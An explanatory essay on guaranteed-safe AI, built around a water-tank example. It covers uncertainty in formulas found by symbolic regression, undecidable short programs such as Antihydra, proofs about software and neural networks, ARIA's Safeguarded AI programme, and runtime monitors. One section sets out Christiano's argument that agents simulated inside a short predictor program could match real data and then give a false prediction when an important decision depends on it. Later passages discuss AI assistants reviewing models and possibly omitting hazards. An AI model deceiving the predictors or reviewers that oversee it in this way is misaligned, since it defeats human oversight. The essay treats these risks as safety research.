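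A reviewer might ask for error bars. *Are you sure?* (Reuter and Olivetti de Franca, 2026) reviews methods for stating the uncertainty of formulas found by symbolic regression, and covers the only 18 relevant papers its search found. The standard method calculates how much the fitted parameters could vary and how much this would change the prediction. For the straight line, it typically gives a 95% interval of about 5.1 to 5.5 for the average drain at 100 cm. The true value, 5.0, lies outside this interval because the method assumes the relationship is a straight line and allows for error only in the line's slope and height.

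Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the shape of the noise. The engineer fits the formula to 61 of the 100 readings and sets the other 39 aside. She sorts the formula's errors on those 39 by size and takes the 38th smallest, which would be about 0.2 cm. A new reading will fall within 0.2 cm of the prediction at least 95% of the time if the new and old readings are exchangeable, meaning shuffling them would make no statistical difference. A reading at 100 cm is not exchangeable with readings from 40 to 60 cm, so the guarantee doesn't apply where the engineer needs it. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca warn that time series can violate the condition too.

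Methods that keep several formulas do better here. A difference of 2 nats means odds of about 7 to 1, so if these were the only candidates, the straight line would have a probability of 87% and the power law 13%. A planner that used both would assign a 13% chance to the higher pump limit being unsafe. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca describe a method by Bomarito and Leser that applies this idea to a population of formulas. It introduces the data gradually, reweights the formulas as it goes, and replaces unlikely ones with variants of likely ones. On noisy data, it had lower errors than three genetic programs. But its probabilities cover only the formulas in the final population, so if the search never proposed the power law, the planner would still treat the straight line as certain.

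In another study in the survey, Agapitos and colleagues averaged the predictions of many formulas. The averages were consistently more accurate than the baseline and never became undefined, even outside the range of the data. But to audit an average of 30 formulas, a reviewer has to read all 30. For an audit, it may be better to require that a safety property hold under every formula within, say, 7 nats of the best. The power law is well within that range, and including it would lower the pump limit to 5.

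### Short programs whose behaviour nobody can predict

The tank is easy to reason about because a fuller tank drains faster, which pulls the level back. Other programs have no such tendency, and some very short ones have defeated everyone who has studied them. Here is one:

```
h, c = 8, 0
while c != -1:
    c += 2 if h % 2 == 0 else -1
    h += h // 2
```

At each step, c rises by 2 if h is even and falls by 1 if h is odd. Then h grows by half, rounded down. So h runs through 8, 12, 18, 27 and 40 while c runs through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 5. The program stops if c reaches −1. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra*, nobody had proved by late October 2026 whether it ever stops.

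The program summarises a Turing machine called Antihydra. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Antihydra has six states and two symbols, so its table has 12 entries. The table takes about 56 bits to write down, the same as seven characters of text.

People have simulated the program for 2³⁸ steps (about 275 billion), at which point c is above 2³⁷. If h were even or odd at random, the chance of c ever falling back to −1 would be less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion. The program therefore almost certainly runs forever, but this is not a proof, because h is not random. A proof would have to rule out a long run of odd values, which seems to require progress on old questions about the powers of 3/2. An environment model could have the same form, with "the tank overflows" in place of "c reaches −1". A reviewer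 could read that model in a minute and predict any single step by hand, but nobody could prove that the tank never overflows.

Brubaker's *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* distinguishes between knowing a machine's rules and knowing what it is doing. Describing a machine only by its rules is like describing a pocket calculator by what its transistors do. Busy beaver hunters try to find the longest time a machine of a given size can run before it stops, so they have to determine whether each machine of that size ever stops.

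They have finished this for five states, where the record is 47,176,870 steps. Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to the July edition of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026). For six states, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 undecided machines as of October 30, 2026, counting equivalent machines once. That is down from 964 on September 8, according to the September edition of *TMBR* (2026), which credits AI solvers with much of that month's progress. AI may well settle many of the remaining cases.

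Testing can't distinguish some six-state Turing machines that eventually stop from ones that run forever. These machines do stop, but only after so many steps that, as Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains, nobody could physically write out the number in standard notation.

A reviewer doesn't have to solve such problems, because developers can choose a different model. They could require a proof of the safety property for every model and reject any model without one. They could also allow only models with a limited number of states. If the tank program rounds everything to 0.01 cm, there are 10,001 levels, 501 pump settings from 0 to 5, and two valve conditions, or about 10 million combinations. A laptop can check within seconds that none of them leads to a level above 100. This kind of check doesn't work on Antihydra, because h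 grows without limit.

### Could a short program contain agents?

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger way a short model could go wrong. He considered an idealised predictor that runs every program, keeps those that reproduce the data so far, and gives shorter ones more weight. One such program simulates our universe and reads off the data at the right place, such as the sensor on a particular tank. Another simulates a different universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that such predictors exist and want to influence decisions based on them. They could display a copy of the tank's data in a conspicuous place in their universe, then switch to a false prediction when an important decision depends on it.

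The second program might be shorter. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to specify the laws of either universe and another 300 to locate the tank's sensor. The beings can choose a place that takes only 50 bits to locate. If they divide their efforts among 2¹⁰⁰ streams of data that seem worth influencing, specifying this stream takes another 100 bits. Their program is then 1,150 bits long and the honest one 1,300. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument depends on the beings being able to concentrate on data that matter, while the honest program must specify one sensor among all the places in the universe.

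One reply is that the honest program could also be shortened by describing its sensor as one that somebody relies on for an important decision, which would remove much of the beings' advantage. Another reply is that a program soon loses its influence after a false prediction, because the data contradict it. This limits how often the beings could deceive the predictor, although one deception at the right moment might be enough.

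For environment models, the most important reply is that nobody could run such a program. It would have to simulate the history of a universe up to the evolution of intelligent life, and then those beings' calculations about our universe. A search that tests programs on a real computer with a time limit could never select it. Christiano's argument therefore gives us reason to distrust the idealised predictor, but little reason to worry about a 250-character program for a water tank.

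Agents could get into a practical model in a more ordinary way. If a plant's log records what its operators do, a very accurate model has to predict those people, and it may have to plan as they do to predict them well. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be a general AI system. They suggest listing everything a person might do without predicting which they will do. A proof must then cover every possibility. For the tank, the model could state that the operator may choose any pump setting from 0 to 5 at any minute. This doesn't help predict the operator, but it is enough for the no-overflow proof and leaves no room for an agent inside the model.

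### A model, a specification and a verifier

The scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI has three parts. The environment model describes the effects of the system's actions, the safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. In the tank example, the model is the tank program, the specification is that the level never passes 100, and the evidence is the proof for pump settings up to 5. The AI system that chooses the settings can remain a black box, because the verifier can check its outputs.

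Dalrymple and colleagues grade environment models by how much safety they would provide if developers could build them successfully.

| Level | Environment model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models made by people |
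| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

A neural predictor is at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues think that programs written by language models could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check them. They expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. Compression could help produce candidates for level 3, but even a short model reaches that level only after people have audited it.

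Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing. At level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof of any length, and people need to understand only those lines.

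They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that the most worrying AI systems would be ones that reliably carry out complicated plans. If a system can do that, the world must be predictable enough for a sufficiently accurate model to exist. This is a reasonable argument that such a model exists, but the model might consist of billions of weights inside the system, which would put it at level 1. An equally accurate model may or may not exist at level 3.

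### Proofs about programs and proofs about networks

The tank proof is short because the argument for a single minute covers every later minute. Proofs about ordinary software are much longer. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a secure operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C, and proving that they meet their specification originally took about 20 person-years. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a US military research programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood hackers' attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But Ammann adds that the work needed for a proof has historically scaled poorly with system size.

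Proofs about neural networks use a different method. Many networks consist of units that output their input if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can easily find its largest and smallest outputs. But there can be too many on-off patterns to check one by one. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system described earlier uses 45 networks, each with about 13,000 weights and 300 of these units, so each network has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools avoid checking most of them by calculating the range of each unit's input. For example, if a unit receives 2x − y, where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 1, its input is between 1 and 4. The unit is therefore always on, and the tool can skip every pattern in which the unit is off.

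In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used the tool Reluplex to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One was that a network never advises the pilot to carry on when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took hours. Verification competitions have since included image networks with more than 100 million weights, though the properties checked are usually narrow, for example that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label.

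These properties relate a network's output to its input. Showing that two aircraft never collide also requires a model of how aircraft move. If that model is a neural network too, the proof has to cover inputs that could never occur. The small tank network reads the last ten levels, so its possible inputs include a level that jumps from 10 cm to 90 cm in a minute. Training doesn't determine what the network predicts for such an input, and it might well predict an overflow. The proof would then fail because of a history the real tank could never produce. Reviewers could exclude impossible histories, but they would first have to state what is physically possible, which is part of what they would have learned from a readable model.

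One can often use a readable model without verifying the network that makes the decisions. Hunt (2024), in *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models*, argues that symbolic environment models are easier to verify than neural ones, and presents a system that uses a symbolic model to keep a learned policy safe during and after training. For the tank, a filter based on the readable model could block any pump setting above 5.

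Ammann also recommends certificates, which are small mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For the tank, the certificate is the set of levels from 0 to 100, together with the fact that no allowed step leads out of it. Nobody could write down such a set by hand for a complicated system, but an AI system could search for one and might represent it as a second neural network. A small, trusted program would then check the certificate.

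### Checking what the proof is about

Ammann directs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. In its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematically verified gatekeepers. In its revised thesis of May 2026, it considers timely international agreement less likely. AI has also progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that let existing AI agents produce proofs. According to Ammann, as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to review those most carefully.

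In November 2026 an Anthropic employee, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean version has 17.4 million lines, and according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), six checkers accept it although nobody can explain why it works. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. People can still be confident in the result because the conjecture is short enough for them to check that the Lean file states it correctly.

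Checking that a formal proof states the intended theorem is essential. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released in October 2026 contained valid proofs of something other than the theorem the accompanying paper claimed.

The same can happen with an environment model. Suppose the tank's sensor cannot read above 100, so the log shows 100 whenever the tank overflows. A search for a short, accurate program would probably find one that ends with `min(100, new)`. In that model, the statement "the level never passes 100" is true for every pump setting. A proof checker would accept the proof, which is valid, and would not detect that the real tank still overflows. A reviewer who compared the specification with the model might notice that "level" now means the sensor reading instead of the amount of water.

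### Models of thousands of lines

The specification for a large model may be short, but the assumptions are spread throughout the model. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need a full working week to read PoE-World's 4,000-line model of a video game, and would probably have forgotten the first rules by the end.

AI assistants can do much of this work. An assistant could collect every rule that affects the player's speed on a conveyor belt, or look for contradictory rules, like the two skeleton rules in OneLife. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems propose and criticise specifications, and find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. A reviewer can understand such a case without knowing the logical notation. ARIA's programme is funding tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and aims to let a small human team audit the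 work of a much larger group of AI agents.

Reviewers can check some of the assistant's answers without trusting it. If it reports that a series of pump settings makes the model overflow, they can run the model with those settings. If it supplies a proof, they can run the proof checker. But if it reports only that it read the code and found no problems, they have little to check. An explanation can also mislead them by describing what a rule was meant to do instead of what the code does. Reviewers could test an explanation by using it to predict the model's output in a few new cases.

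Developers could also measure how good the review is by secretly planting faults in the model. If they plant 20, the reviewers and their assistant might find 15 of them, along with six real faults. If the review also caught three quarters of the real faults, there were eight, and two remain. This estimate of the remaining faults is too low if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. That is likely when the same language model wrote the environment model and reviews it, since an error in what it learned about valves would affect both tasks.

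Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned the assistants are. A proof checker limits the damage from a bad proof, but it doesn't help if an assistant leaves an important hazard off its list.

### A correct proof about a wrong model

Any proof about the tank applies to the program, and the real tank may behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

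(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the tank program has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any given minute. Over a year, which has 525,600 minutes, the guarantee falls to 59%. A wrong prediction doesn't always cause an overflow, so the real risk of overflow may be far lower, but the proof can't show that. The value of ε must come from measurements and judgement, and the records of a single tank could hardly establish a value that low.

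The no-overflow proof has little room for error. Suppose dirt gradually blocks 5% of the drain. At a level of 100, the drain then removes 4.75 cm a minute, so a pump running at 5 makes the tank overflow if the valve is stuck. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the drain is false. If the pump limit were lowered to 4.5, the proof would hold for any drain that keeps at least 90% of its capacity. The developers could decide how much pumping speed to give up to allow for blockage by checking how dirty such drains get.

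Monitors can also check the assumptions while the system runs. ARIA's programme includes monitors that compare new observations with the environment model and report anomalies that might affect safety. At a level of 64, a drain that is 5% blocked removes 0.2 cm a minute less than the model predicts. If readings have errors of 0.1 cm, averaging ten of them would make the difference obvious. A stuck valve would cause a difference of 4 cm, which would show up in a single reading. The monitor could then hand control to a simple backup that switches the pump off.

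This works only if the warning comes early enough. If the drain suddenly blocked completely while the valve was stuck, a pump running at 5 would raise the level from 80 to 100 in four minutes, so a monitor that checks every minute should have time to stop the pump. ACAS Xu has only one second to give its advice, and if two aircraft are on a collision course, a backup might have no time to correct that advice.
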